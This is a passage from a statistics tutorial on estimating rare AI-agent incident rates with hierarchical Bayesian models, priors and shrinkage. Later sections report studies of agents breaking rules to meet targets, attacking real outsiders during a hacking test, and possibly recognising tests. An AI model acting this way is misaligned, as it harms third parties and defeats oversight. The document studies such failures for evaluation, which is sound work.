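| HalfNormal(1) | 1.96 | 47 | 0.9% |
| Half-Cauchy, scale 1 | 12.7 | over a billion | 8% |

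At $\tau=0.1$, 95% of families have failure rates within a factor of 1.2 of the typical family's. Before the agent has run, HalfNormal(0.1) therefore nearly rules out a prone family, one that fails far more often than most. The half-Cauchy prior has the opposite problem, because it puts much of its probability on values of $\tau$ at which most families fail either almost never or almost always.

In the first HiBayES example, which compares coding with reasoning, Luettgau and colleagues use Normal(0, 1) for the overall mean and HalfNormal(0.1) for the spread between domains. They call these priors "mildly informative". A spread of 0.1 makes gaps of more than about 0.3 in log-odds unlikely, yet the two estimated success rates were 1.8 apart. The description does little harm in this example because there were thousands of items, enough data to outweigh the priors. For their agent benchmark,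 where each model attempted each task only ten times, they chose a wider HalfNormal(0.5) for the tasks. They also gave the prior strength $s$ a Gamma(1, 0.1) distribution, which has a mean of 10 and leaves less than a 1% chance that $s$ exceeds 50. In outcome B, where the incidents suggest that families are alike, that prior would nearly rule out strong pooling.

None of these numbers suits rare incidents, but the **prior predictive check** that Luettgau and colleagues recommend would reveal the problem. The analyst simulates data from the priors alone, before fitting the model, and revises the priors if the simulated data look implausible. With Normal(0, 1) and HalfNormal(0.1), fewer than one simulated test in a million would have three or fewer incidents in 1,000 runs. A developer who expects a table of zeros would reject those priors.

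The same approach works for $s$. If the average rate is 0.3%, the chance that at least one of 20 families fails in more than 6% of runs is 25% at $s=5$, 5% at $s=50$ and practically zero at $s=1{,}000$. A developer can say which of these is closest to what they expect without knowing what a beta distribution is.

### What three incidents can settle

To see how much the choice matters, the developer can compare how well different values of $s$ explain the results. This table shows the likelihood for each value of $s$, with $m$ fixed at 0.3%, divided by the likelihood when all families have the same rate.

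| | $s=5$ | $s=50$ | $s=1{,}000$ | No heterogeneity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome A | 72 | 36 | 2.1 | 1 |
| Outcome B | 0.0075 | 0.32 | 0.93 | 1 |

Outcome A is strong evidence against nearly equal rates, but it barely distinguishes $s=5$ from $s=50$, since a likelihood ratio of 2 would only move someone from even odds to two to one. The estimated rate for a clean family is about five times as high at $s=50$ as at $s=5$, so the prior has a large effect on that estimate.

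Outcome B is strong evidence against $s=5$ but only weak evidence against $s=50$. A developer who thought $s=50$ was three times as probable as no heterogeneity before the test would think the two about equally probable after it. The outcome provides almost no evidence about whether the families are identical or merely similar, because the ratio for $s=1{,}000$ is close to 1.

### Why the heterogeneity estimate collapses to zero

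In outcome B, maximum likelihood puts the heterogeneity at exactly zero, and a simple rule explains why. If all families had the same low failure rate, the variance of their incident counts would be about equal to the mean count. Adding a little heterogeneity improves the fit only if the observed variance is larger than that. With equal numbers of runs and rare incidents, the condition is

$$\sum_j (y_j-\bar y)^2 > \sum_j y_j,$$

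where $\bar y$ is the average number of incidents per family. In outcome A, the left side is 8.55 and the right side is 3, so the estimated heterogeneity is positive. In outcome B, the left side is 2.55, and the estimate collapses to zero.

With three incidents in 20 families, the estimate is positive only when at least two incidents fall in the same family. Even if the true value of $s$ were 50, the three incidents would fall in three different families 39% of the time. Maximum likelihood would then give every family the same rate, even though the true rates differ greatly.

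Gelman (2006), in *Prior distributions for variance parameters in hierarchical models*, explains that no dataset can completely rule out equal groups, because the likelihood approaches a finite value above zero as the spread between groups shrinks to zero. The prior's shape near zero spread can therefore strongly influence the result, even if the analyst meant the prior to be neutral.

### The debate over default priors

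For years, many analysts gave $\tau^2$ an inverse-gamma prior with both parameters set to a small number such as 0.001. This prior simplified computation, and the examples for BUGS, an early program for Bayesian models, used it. It looked uninformative because it is nearly flat in $\log\tau$.

Gelman showed that an inverse-gamma prior can be highly informative, using results from eight schools that coached pupils for the SAT, an American university admission test. The model pools the effects of coaching, measured in points, and $\tau$ is the spread of those effects between schools. With a uniform prior on $\tau$, the data supported a range of values below 20 points. An inverse-gamma(1, 1) prior concentrated its probability between 0.5 and 5 points, where the likelihood was nearly flat, and the posterior reproduced the prior. With both parameters at 0.001, the prior had an even sharper peak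 near zero. Making the parameters smaller doesn't help, because the posterior keeps changing with them without approaching a valid limit.

The effect of such a default depends on the scale. In the school example, inverse-gamma(1, 1) forced strong pooling because a spread of a few points is small on a test scored from 200 to 800. On the log-odds scale, the same prior gives only a 2% probability to $\tau$ below 0.5, so it would make strong pooling of failure rates nearly impossible. An analyst who copies a prior's parameters from one application to another may therefore get the opposite of the original effect.

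For most problems, Gelman recommended starting with a uniform prior on $\tau$, which gives a valid posterior in the normal model if there are at least three groups. With fewer than about five groups, he preferred a half-t distribution, a family that includes the half-Cauchy. When he kept only three of the eight schools, the uniform prior left implausibly large values of $\tau$ in the posterior, and a half-Cauchy with a scale of 25 points removed most of them.

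Gelman expected his reasoning to extend to logistic models, but the rule about the number of groups can fail for rare incidents. Only one family in outcome A has both clean runs and incidents. A rate of 1% and a rate of practically zero explain the others equally well. For very large $\tau$, the likelihood therefore falls only in proportion to $1/\tau$, and in outcome C it levels off above zero. In both cases, a uniform prior on $\tau$ with no upper limit gives no valid posterior, even with 20 families. A half-Cauchy or half-normal prior avoids this.

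Polson and Scott (2012), in *On the Half-Cauchy Prior for a Global Scale Parameter*, argued that the half-Cauchy should replace the inverse-gamma as the default prior. The density of an inverse-gamma prior drops to zero at $\tau=0$, however close to zero its peak lies, so it pushes the posterior away from complete pooling. The half-Cauchy density is positive at $\tau=0$. In their calculations for a normal model, the half-Cauchy gave a lower average squared error than the James–Stein estimator, a classical shrinkage method, when the true effects were close to zero, and about the same error elsewhere. Other priors gave even lower error near zero but higher error for larger effects.

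Their calculations assume equally precise, normally distributed observations, whereas most families in an agent test have no incidents and so provide no usable estimate of their log-odds. The argument against the inverse-gamma prior still applies, because it concerns the prior's behaviour near zero. The argument for such a heavy tail is weaker, because a table of zeros may not rule out absurdly large values of $\tau$ as data with many incidents would.

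A 2018 post on Gelman's blog, *How about zero-excluding priors for hierarchical variance parameters to improve computation*, describes a later move from half-Cauchy and similar priors to the half-normal with a scale of 1, which has lighter tails. In the table above, this prior allows for a failure-prone family without making one likely, so it is a sensible starting point for rare incidents.

The post also covers priors for analysts who want a single best estimate of $\tau$ instead of a full posterior. A gamma distribution with shape 2 has zero density at $\tau=0$, so the best estimate can't be exactly zero, though it can come arbitrarily close. A full Bayesian analysis doesn't need this protection because it averages over all values of $\tau$. The post then suggests excluding a region around zero to make computation easier, and treating "no heterogeneity" as a separate model. In a comment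 on the post, Dan Simpson expected such priors to lead to worse predictions and to be hard to calibrate. For a developer, the bigger risk is treating a positive estimate of $\tau$ as evidence that the families differ when it is positive only because the prior excludes zero.

### When weak priors increase pooling

Wide priors on every parameter can have unexpected effects in larger models. In *When Bayes goes bad*, Kuh, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) investigated a survey of coronavirus antibodies in Melbourne in late 2020, in which 77 of 4,799 blood samples tested positive. They fitted a hierarchical logistic model and added the donor's area, postcode, socio-economic group, sex and age in turn. The estimated prevalence fell with each addition.

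The fall could have been a correction for the fact that blood donors aren't a random sample of the city. To check, the researchers used the model to predict the donors' own results. Those predictions should have stayed close to the observed share of positive tests, but they fell too, so correcting for the sample couldn't explain the fall.

Kuh and colleagues trace the fall to weak priors on the logistic coefficients. As they added variables, the weak priors led to more partial pooling between groups of donors. The extra pooling changed the model's estimate of how often the antibody test gave false positives, which lowered the estimated prevalence. The test's false-positive rate was uncertain because the only data on it were three false positives in 800 samples taken before the pandemic.

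An agent developer could easily build a similar model, with rare incidents, an imperfect grader and features such as the tool, the type of attack and the length of the task. Priors that look vague individually can combine into a strong prior on the failure rates. For example, if five coefficients each have a Normal(0, 2.5) prior, their sum has a standard deviation of 5.6. With a baseline rate of 50%, that puts 41% of the prior probability on failure rates below 1% or above 99%. The developer should repeat the prior predictive check after adding each feature, and confirm that the fitted model still reproduces the overall share of incidents in the test.

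### Priors from earlier agents

Earlier test results are the most obvious source of better priors. Luettgau and colleagues suggest using what evaluators know about models from the same family or developer. They also imagine a system that stores the posterior from each evaluation to use as the prior for the next.

A prior based on an old version's results may mislead if the agent has changed. Suppose the old version had five incidents in 5,000 runs, and the developer uses Beta(5, 4995) as the prior for the new one. The new version fails in 1% of runs, ten times the old rate, and has ten incidents in 1,000 runs. The posterior mean is 0.25%, with a 95% credible interval from 0.14% to 0.39%. The interval excludes the true rate because the old runs outnumber the new ones five to one. With more old runs at the same failure rate, the estimate would be even further from 1%.

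One remedy is to discount the old runs. If each counts as a tenth of a run, the prior becomes Beta(0.5, 499.5), the posterior mean rises to 0.70%, and the interval, from about 0.34% to 1.2%, now includes the true rate. But the right discount depends on how similar the two versions are, which the developer has to judge because it can't be estimated from the old data. A developer who has added a new tool or retrained the agent on a different kind of task has good reason to discount heavily.

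Old results may be more useful for estimating the heterogeneity than the average, particularly after a clean table like outcome C. But the way failures cluster can change too. If the developer fixed the families that used to fail, the remaining failures may be spread more evenly. A new tool could also create a failure-prone family that no earlier version had. The old suite's value of $s$ is therefore worth including as one of several possibilities.

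### Reporting a range over several priors

If informed people would choose different priors, the analyst can fit the model with each and report the range of answers. **Imprecise probability** is a formal version of this approach, in which the analyst replaces the single prior with a set of priors and reports the lowest and highest results across the set.

*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea in a method called HIP-LLM. Within each domain, such as coding, HIP-LLM uses the beta-binomial model with success rates in place of failure rates. The mean has a Beta($a$, $b$) prior, and the prior strength has a Gamma($c$, $d$) prior. The user gives a range for each of $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, and the software fits the model at many points within those ranges. It then weights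 the results by the deployment mix and reports an envelope, a band that contains all the resulting posterior distributions. It can also calculate the probability that a language model will complete the next 10 or 20 tasks without a failure.

The ranges must be translated into rates, like any other prior. In the paper's example, an assessor believes the average reliability in a domain is between 80% and 90%. The researchers express this with $a$ between 8 and 18 and $b$ between 2 and 4. But $a=8$ and $b=4$ give a mean of $8/12$, or 67%, so the set includes priors that the assessor would reject, which the researchers would have found by checking every combination of the endpoints.

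The researchers tested the method on GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 3.5, using the same four coding and reasoning benchmarks that HiBayES used for two of its comparisons. Changing the ranges of $a$ and $b$ mainly moved the envelope, while changing $c$ and $d$ mainly made it wider or narrower. GPT-4o scored 91% on one reading benchmark and 55% on another, so its estimated reliability also depended strongly on the deployment mix, meaning how often users brought each kind of task.

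In a simulation with a known success rate of 58.6% and 1,900 results, the set of priors had little effect. When the method used the true deployment mix, its posterior medians ranged from 57.4% to 58.2%. The widest 90% interval ran from 54.5% to 61.0%, only slightly wider than the interval from HiBayES with its single prior. The simulation includes hundreds of failures, so it can't show how well the method works for rare incidents. The medians' range of 0.8 percentage points is small compared with a success rate of 58.6%, but it is more than twice the average failure rate in outcomes A and B.

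HIP-LLM assumes that every task starts in a fresh session and that outcomes are independent. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues warn against applying it to agents, whose tasks can affect one another through memory and tools. A developer can come closer to meeting these assumptions by resetting the agent and its environment before every run and counting only whole runs. Repeated runs of the same scenario would still be correlated, so the model would need a level for scenarios.

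An envelope also depends on which values the analyst includes in the set. For outcome C, letting $s$ range from 5 to 1,000 gives upper bounds on the average rate from 0.31% to 1.20%. At values of $s$ close to zero, each family counts as a single run, and including those values raises the highest bound to about 14%. The envelope doesn't show how plausible that extreme is, so readers need to see which assumption produced each bound.

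### A sensitivity table

A table with one row for each combination of priors provides that information. The developer can build it in five steps:

1. Write down the decisions and their thresholds before fitting anything. For example, a kind of task needs human approval if its estimated failure rate is above 1%, and the agent is ready for release if the upper limit on the average rate is below 0.5%.
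2. Choose two or three priors for the average rate and two or three for the heterogeneity. Translate each into failure rates, and drop any combination that fails a prior predictive check.
3. Fit every combination to the same data.
4. Report the quantities that the decisions depend on, along with the prior and posterior for the heterogeneity.
5. Mark the rows in which a decision changes. Then either collect data that would settle the matter or state which assumption the decision depends on.

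The next table does this for the invented test. To keep the arithmetic simple, it again allows only $s=5$, $s=50$ and $s=1{,}000$. The "mostly alike" prior gives these values probabilities of 5%, 15% and 80%, the "even" prior gives each a third, and the "mostly different" prior gives them 80%, 15% and 5%. The average rate is no longer fixed at 0.3%.

| Prior on the average rate | Prior on heterogeneity | A: failing family | A: clean family | B: family with one incident | C: 95% upper limit on the average rate |
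|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 99) | Mostly alike | 3.9% | 0.12% | 0.52% | 0.40% |
| Beta(1, 99) | Even | 4.8% | 0.08% | 0.78% | 0.70% |
| Beta(1, 99) | Mostly different | 5.4% | 0.06% | 1.3% | 0.83% |
| Beta(1, 999) | Mostly alike | 3.3% | 0.06% | 0.33% | 0.16% |
| Beta(1, 999) | Even | 4.2% | 0.04% | 0.47% | 0.20% |
| Beta(1, 999) | Mostly different | 5.1% | 0.02% | 0.72% | 0.23% |

In outcome A, the failing family's estimated failure rate is far above the 1% threshold in every row, so the developer should require human approval whichever prior they use. The estimate for a clean family varies by a factor of about five. All six values are well below 1%, but the developer has no basis for claiming that a clean family fails in only 0.02% of runs.

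In outcome B, a family with one incident crosses the threshold in only one row, under the assumption that the average rate may be fairly high and families probably differ. Another 100 runs in each of the three families with an incident would be an easy way to find out whether to take that row seriously.

The release decision in outcome C depends on the priors. The upper limit is below 0.5% in four rows and above it in two. The agent passes in all three rows with Beta(1, 999), but that prior adds the equivalent of nearly 1,000 clean runs that nobody did in this test. With Beta(1, 99), the agent passes only if the developer can defend the assumption that the families are mostly alike. If they can't, they should test more families before release.

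## When a few scenarios hold most of the risk

Partial pooling pulls the families' estimates towards each other. If one family holds nearly all of the risk, as outcome A suggests, this seems to be the wrong direction. It can make a dangerous agent look safe, depending on which failure rate the developer takes from the model. The average over the tested families is about right, but the rate in the worst family and the average under real use can both be far too low. A kind of scenario that nobody tested may not affect the estimates at all.

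### The average and the spread

If every family has the same number of runs and the common mean $m$ equals the observed average, shrinkage doesn't change the average over the tested families. In outcome A, it stays at 0.3% for every prior strength. A prior on $m$ shifts the average slightly. The shift can be larger when the riskiest families also have the fewest runs, which has caused problems in hospital statistics, described at the end of this section.

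The estimates do, however, vary less from family to family than the true rates. To see why, write $\hat p_j$ for the posterior mean of family $j$, and split the distance between the family's true rate and the common mean into two parts:

$$p_j-m=(p_j-\hat p_j)+(\hat p_j-m).$$

Square both sides and average over all the rates and test results that the model allows. The product of the two parts averages to zero, because $\hat p_j$ is the mean of $p_j$ given the data, so errors above and below it cancel. That leaves the law of total variance:

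$$\operatorname{Var}(p_j)=\operatorname{Var}(\hat p_j)+\operatorname{E}\big[\operatorname{Var}(p_j\mid\text{data})\big].$$

The last term is the uncertainty that remains about a family's rate after the test. No finite number of runs removes it completely, so posterior means vary less than true rates on average. In the beta-binomial model, the variance of the posterior means is $n/(n+s)$ times the true variance. This fraction is also the weight on the family's own data in its posterior mean. Observed rates vary more than true rates on average, because chance adds to their variance. With 50 runs per family, the standard deviations are as follows.

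| Prior strength $s$ | Posterior means, relative to true rates | Observed rates, relative to true rates |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95% | 105% |
| 50 | 71% | 141% |
| 1,000 | 22% | 458% |

Outcome C is the extreme case. All 20 families have the same result and therefore the same posterior mean, so the estimates have zero spread. With $s=50$ and a population mean of 0.14%, each estimate is 0.07%. Yet under the same assumptions, there is a 28% chance that at least one of the 20 families fails in more than 1% of runs. In those cases, a developer who reported the highest posterior mean as the worst family's rate would underestimate it by a factor of 14 or more.

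At $s=50$, each of the 19 clean families in outcome A has an estimated rate of 0.15%, but there is about an even chance that at least one of them has a rate above 1%. Counting the families whose posterior mean is above 1% gives one, which is too low, since the expected number of families with rates above 1% is about 1.7. The count can also be too high. In outcome B, the three families with an incident each have a posterior mean of 1.15%, so the count is three, but the expected number is about 1.9.

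The simplest remedy is to compute the highest of the 20 rates, or the number of rates above 1%, from each posterior draw rather than from the posterior means.

Sometimes a report needs a single number for each family, for instance in a chart of how risk varies. For that purpose Louis (1984), in *Estimating a Population of Parameter Values Using Bayes and Empirical Bayes Methods*, proposed stretching the posterior means away from their average until their variance matches the variance that the model expects of the true rates. With many families, the stretching factor is approximately

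$$a=\sqrt{1+\frac{\text{average posterior variance}}{\text{variance of the posterior means}}}.$$

For outcome A at $s=50$, the stretch factor $a$ is about 1.3. The failing family's estimate rises from 3.2% to 4.0%, each clean family's falls from 0.15% to 0.11%, and the average stays at 0.3%. The stretched estimates describe the families as a group better, but the original posterior mean is a better estimate for any one family.

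Shen and Louis (1998) went further in *Triple-Goal Estimates in Two-Stage Hierarchical Models*, seeking one set of estimates that would give a good histogram, a good ranking and reasonable individual values. Their method averages the families' posterior distributions, takes evenly spaced percentiles of the result, one per family, and assigns them by rank. In outcome A at $s=50$, the highest value is about 3.0% and goes to the failing family. The next is about 1.1%, but the 19 clean families tie for second place. The histogram therefore suggests that one of the clean families may well fail in about 1% of runs, though we can't tell from the data which one.

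All of these remedies depend on the fitted model being correct. If the analyst has set $s$ to 1,000 when the true value is nearer 5, the posterior draws themselves will vary too little, and stretching the estimates to match them won't fix that.

### When real use concentrates on one family

Shrinkage moves estimated risk from one family to others, which matters when some families make up more of real use than others. Suppose the failing family in outcome A makes up 40% of real use and the other 19 share the rest equally.

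| Prior strength $s$ | Estimated failure rate in real use | Expected incidents in 10,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.40% | 40 |
| 50 | 1.35% | 135 |
| 5 | 2.2% | 221 |

The observed rates, with no pooling, would give 40% of 6%, or 2.4%. The pooled estimates all lie between that figure and the 0.3% average of the test, and a short formula shows where:

$$\text{estimate}=0.3\%+\frac{n}{n+s}\,(2.4\%-0.3\%).$$

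The model therefore shrinks the extra risk from the deployment mix by the same factor as the family's own result. At $s=1{,}000$, less than a twentieth of that extra risk is left. If the family's true rate is 6%, the estimate of 0.40% is too low by a factor of six, even though the average over the tested families was exactly right.

The 2.4% estimate may still be too high, because three incidents in 50 runs could partly reflect bad luck, which some shrinkage corrects for. Averaging over the three values of $s$, weighted by their probabilities after outcome A (65%, 33% and 2%), gives about 1.9%. Even with $s$ fixed at 50, the estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval from roughly 0.4% to 3%.

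Strong pooling errs in the opposite direction for a customer who never uses the failing family. That customer's estimated failure rate is 0.29% at $s=1{,}000$ and 0.03% at $s=5$, so strong pooling would overstate the risk by a factor of about ten if families really differ that much.

Before release, the developer may have only a rough idea of the deployment mix. At $s=50$, the estimate is 0.45% if the failing family makes up 10% of the mix and 1.95% if it makes up 60%. In this example, learning how customers will use the agent is as useful as learning $s$, and may be much easier.

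### Two agents with the same average

Even a correct average failure rate doesn't show how the harm is spread across customers. Suppose 1,000 customers are divided evenly among the 20 families, and each makes 100 runs in a single family. An agent that fails in 0.3% of runs in every family should cause about 300 incidents. So should an agent that fails in 6% of runs in one family and never in the rest, but all of its incidents would fall on the 50 customers in that family.

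| | Same rate everywhere | All risk in one family |
|---|---|---|
| Customers with at least one incident | 26% | 5% |
| Customers with two or more incidents | 4% | 5% |
| Average number of incidents per affected customer | 1.2 | 6 |

With the first agent, about 260 customers have an incident, and most of them have just one. With the second, nearly all of the 50 customers in the bad family have an incident, and 98% of them have several. Which agent is worse depends on the harm. If a single incident is a nuisance but repeated ones would ruin a business, the second agent is worse. The second agent is also easier to fix, because requiring human approval for one kind of task would prevent all 300 incidents. No such restriction would prevent many of the first agent's incidents.

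### Kinds of scenario that nobody tested

So far, the test has included the risky family. Suppose instead that one in 20 kinds of scenario is prone to failure, and that the developer draws 20 kinds at random from a very large number. The chance of missing every prone kind is $0.95^{20}$, or 36%. The developer would need to draw 59 kinds to have a 95% chance of including at least one prone kind. Extra runs of the 20 chosen kinds don't change either number.

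A test produces an incident only if it includes a prone kind of scenario and the agent fails in at least one of those runs. If the agent fails in 6% of runs on prone kinds and never fails on the others, a test of 20 kinds with 50 runs each has a 38% chance of producing no incidents. Spreading the same 1,000 runs over 100 kinds, with ten runs each, reduces that chance to 10%. The agent is then more likely to complete all the runs of any given prone kind without failing, but the test includes five prone kinds on average instead of one.

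Finding one prone family of scenarios is weak evidence about how many others exist. If outcome A means that one of 20 randomly chosen families is prone, the exact 95% interval for the share of prone families runs from 0.1% to 25%. If the agent fails 6% of the time in each prone family, its average failure rate over new families could be anywhere from about 0.01% to 1.5%.

The same arithmetic applies to real benchmarks with clean results. Li, Fung and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*, present ODCV-Bench, a set of 40 scenarios in which an agent can reach a performance target only by breaking a rule. Claude Opus 4.7 broke none in 80 runs, two in each scenario. The researchers base their upper bound on the 40 scenarios instead of the 80 runs, and get 8.81% for the share of such scenarios in which the model would fail.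 (Their interval is two-sided. The one-sided bound is 7.2%.)

Random sampling is also an optimistic assumption, because the sample cannot include a kind of failure that no tester has imagined. A narrow posterior for the failure rate in a new family does not rule out such failures.

### How unevenly agents fail

This matters mainly if agents' failure rates differ substantially between scenarios. Published tests suggest that they do, although most of these tests were designed to provoke failures and so have failure rates far above 0.3%.

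In ODCV-Bench, scenarios that look almost alike can have very different failure rates. In one scenario, the agent checks whether experimental data meet a statistical threshold and prepares a journal submission. In another, it does much the same work for a research grant renewal. Across the tested models, misconduct occurred in 66.7% of runs of the first scenario and 4.5% of runs of the second. A tester who sorted scenarios by the work involved would probably put the two in one family, with a combined failure rate of about 36%, which is far from the rate of either scenario.

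Li and colleagues ran each scenario with two prompts, one that ordered the agent to reach the target and one that only made the target attractive, so we can check whether the same scenarios fail twice. Among 473 complete pairs from 12 models, the agent failed under both prompts in 109. We would expect about 57 if each model's failures under the two prompts were independent. The implied correlation between two runs of a scenario is nearly 0.6, which corresponds to a prior strength $s$ below 1 in the beta-binomial model. By that measure, these scenarios differ much more in failure rate than scenarios in a family with $s=5$.

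That number may not carry over to rare incidents. All runs used a temperature of zero, which makes repeated behaviour more likely, and language models graded them without human checks. The correlation is also between runs of the same scenario, while $s$ in the invented test describes whole families, which average over several scenarios. Li and colleagues say that their results can't serve as estimates of incident rates in deployment. Still, the results give a developer who needs a prior for $s$ little reason to assume that failures are spread evenly.

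Changes between versions can be just as uneven. *COVENANT* (Wang, Zheng and Wei, 2026) describes a system that turns written instructions, such as an airline's booking policy, into a flowchart and makes an agent follow it one step at a time. In tests on 120 tasks with 25 combinations of agent software and language model, the success rate rose from 43.2% to 73.1% over all 3,000 paired attempts, and it rose in every combination.

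Performance on the airline tasks, though, fell by four percentage points. There were 73 cases in which the original agent succeeded and the agent with COVENANT failed. Five tasks accounted for 62 of these, and a single task accounted for 24, one in nearly every combination. That task required the agent to cancel every booking that met a condition, but the flowchart couldn't represent repeating a step for several bookings, so the agent often stopped after the first.

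These were failures to complete a task, not safety incidents, but the statistical problem is the same. A developer who looked only at the average would see an improvement of 30 points. A hierarchical model of the change between versions would also pull the airline estimate towards that improvement, and if the airline tasks had few runs, it could make a real decline look like a gain. The defect was easy to find once Wang and colleagues looked at individual tasks, because the same task failed repeatedly.

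### UK AISI's incident of July 2026

In July 2026, during a hacking test run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), some agents acted against real people and organisations that had nothing to do with the test. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, this happened in 10 of 122 runs across seven language models. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. It found no evidence of resulting harm.

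The overall rate of 8% hides large differences between the models.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned action | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| The other five models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

AISI counted 19 actions in those ten runs, but most came from one sustained effort by one agent. Treating them as 19 independent incidents would greatly exaggerate the evidence. Even the ten runs weren't fully independent, because one agent left public messages that later agents found and used. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task look impossible to solve within the rules. The mistake may have encouraged the behaviour, but some agents acted the same way with correct instructions.

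The incident also shows that failures can occur in kinds of scenario nobody has tested. AISI was comparing two simulated computer networks and had not designed the exercise to measure whether agents would deceive strangers. It built a test of that behaviour only after the incident, with 100 simulated scenarios in which an agent has failed at a hacking exercise and could turn to targets outside it. No action in the simulation could reach the real internet.

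In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) ran eight models on the 100 scenarios, two to five times each, and counted the runs in which the agent tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

| Model | Runs | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% |
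| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% |

The eight rates average about 14%, but no model's rate is close to that. The figure for Opus 4.8 may be too low, because 153 of its 200 runs ended early when the model ran out of room for text. The zero rates are also uncertain. If the 300 clean runs of Opus 5.5 were independent, the upper bound on its rate would be 1%. If its three runs of each scenario always ended the same way, the bound would be 3%, and even that would apply only to scenarios like these.

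The table also shows the risk of taking priors from earlier agents. Mythos 5's results would have given a far too pessimistic prior for Mythos 5.1, whose rate was 200 times lower. For OpenAI's models, the prior would have been too optimistic, since the rate rose from zero with GPT-5.5 to 7% and then 32% in the models that followed. The researchers point out that part of the fall in the newer Anthropic models may come from better recognition of the test instead of better behaviour.

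Differences between scenarios were smaller than differences between models, at least for GPT-6 Astra. In *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) report that the model showed this behaviour in 29% of all samples. In the ten scenarios that had produced the behaviour most often in early testing, the rate was 26 of 50, or 52%, so this tenth of the scenarios had less than twice the overall rate. For this model and behaviour, the risk was widespread within the test, and a pooled estimate would summarise the scenarios fairly.

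The wording of the task had a much larger effect. Adding one sentence to those ten scenarios, stating that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope, reduced the failure rate from 26 of 50 to 4 of 49. A developer who grouped both versions in one family would estimate a failure rate of 30%, which is too low for customers who write loose instructions and too high for those who write careful ones.

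Järviniemi and colleagues found a similar jump when they recreated the original incident in simulation. They resumed Mythos 5's task from a summary of its earlier work and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting that its target was a real person outside the exercise. Even with all 16, it continued the attack in 25 of 25 runs. After they added a section with explicit instructions not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25. Whether a scenario includes clear instructions is therefore a plausible feature to record, since it may explain more of the variation in failure rates than task type does.

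All of these tests use hacking exercises. Souly and colleagues acknowledge that models may behave in similarly worrying ways in kinds of scenario they didn't try, and AISI says it can't yet tell how likely the behaviour is in other settings. The percentages are evidence of how unevenly failures can be distributed, but they aren't estimates of how often a customer would encounter a failure.

### The dispute over small hospitals

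Health statisticians have argued for years over whether shrinkage hides bad results. Hospital Compare, a public website for American Medicare patients, published death rates estimated with a hierarchical model. In *The Hospital Compare Mortality Model and the Volume–Outcome Relationship*, Silber, Rosenbaum and colleagues (2010) found that the model understated heart attack death rates at hospitals that treated few heart attack patients, and that adding the number of these patients to the model improved its predictions.

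Suppose, for example, that the national death rate is 15%, the prior strength is 100 patients, and small hospitals each treat 25 patients and have a true death rate of 18%. The model gives each small hospital's own result a weight of only 20%, so its estimates for these hospitals average 15.6%, which is just a fifth of the way from the national rate to the true one. This caution is reasonable for any one hospital, because 25 patients are too few to distinguish 18% from 15%. But a thousand such hospitals have 25,000 patients between them, which is enough to make the gap unmistakable.

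The model fails here because it treats large and small hospitals as exchangeable, although the small ones tend to do worse. There is evidence of a similar pattern for other conditions, including sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *Impact of hospital sepsis case volume on mortality in sepsis patients* combined 17 studies and estimated that the odds of death were 0.90 times as high in hospitals with many sepsis cases as in those with few (95% interval 0.87 to 0.93). The size of the difference varied widely between studies.

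Defenders of shrinkage point out that raw rates from small samples can mislead. After a newspaper named the English hospital trusts with the highest and lowest death rates, Tu and Gilthorpe (2007), in *The most dangerous hospital or the most dangerous equation?*, re-analysed the figures for 152 trusts. The small trusts varied more than the large ones, as expected from chance alone. A league table of raw rates will therefore tend to put small hospitals at both ends, many of them by luck. For the same reason, *Quantifying Geographic Variation in Health Care Outcomes in the United States* applied Bayesian shrinkage to its measures of hospital deaths and complications before reporting them.

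Both sides can be right, because a model can shrink each small hospital's estimated death rate towards the average of other small hospitals instead of the national average. *Evaluating Risk-Adjusted Hospital Performance Using Large-Scale Data on Mortality Rates* partly does this by including a smooth function of patient volume in its model of deaths. But a good small hospital then starts from a worse assumed rate because of its size, which its managers may consider unfair.

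The original problem can easily recur in agent testing. The families with the fewest runs are often those that are expensive to test, such as long tasks with many tools, and the agent may also fail most on these. Suppose these families have ten runs each and a true failure rate of 3%, while the common mean is 0.3% and $s$ is 50. Their estimates will average 0.75%, a quarter of the true rate. The developer can correct this by giving expensive families more runs or by allowing them a different mean in the model. Fairness is no obstacle, since wrongly suspecting a family leads only to extra runs or human approvals.

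## Models that let some scenarios stand apart

A separate mean for expensive families works because the developer knows before the test which families are expensive. In outcome A, the developer had no way to identify the failing family in advance, so the model has to allow for any family's failure rate to be far from the rest. A single beta or bell-shaped population can do that only with a large spread, which weakens the pooling for ordinary families too. Statisticians have several ways to pool most families strongly while keeping the estimates for a few close to their own results.

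### Capping the shrinkage

The simplest remedy is to keep the pooled model but limit how far it can move any estimate. *Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator* shows why a limit can help, using a simulation of ten unknown quantities. Nine had true values between about −0.8 and 1.9, the tenth was 4, and each measurement had a standard error of 1. Over 1,000 repetitions, James–Stein shrinkage cut the total squared error from 10.1 to 8.1. It improved the estimates for the nine similar quantities but nearly doubled the error for the tenth, from 1.08 to 2.04.

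Efron and Morris (1975), in *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and Its Generalizations*, apply a rule that lets an estimate move towards the average, but never by more than a set number of standard errors. For a family with an observed failure rate above the average, the rule is

$$\hat p_j^{\,\text{capped}}=\max\left(\hat p_j,\ \frac{y_j}{n_j}-D\,\sigma_j\right),$$

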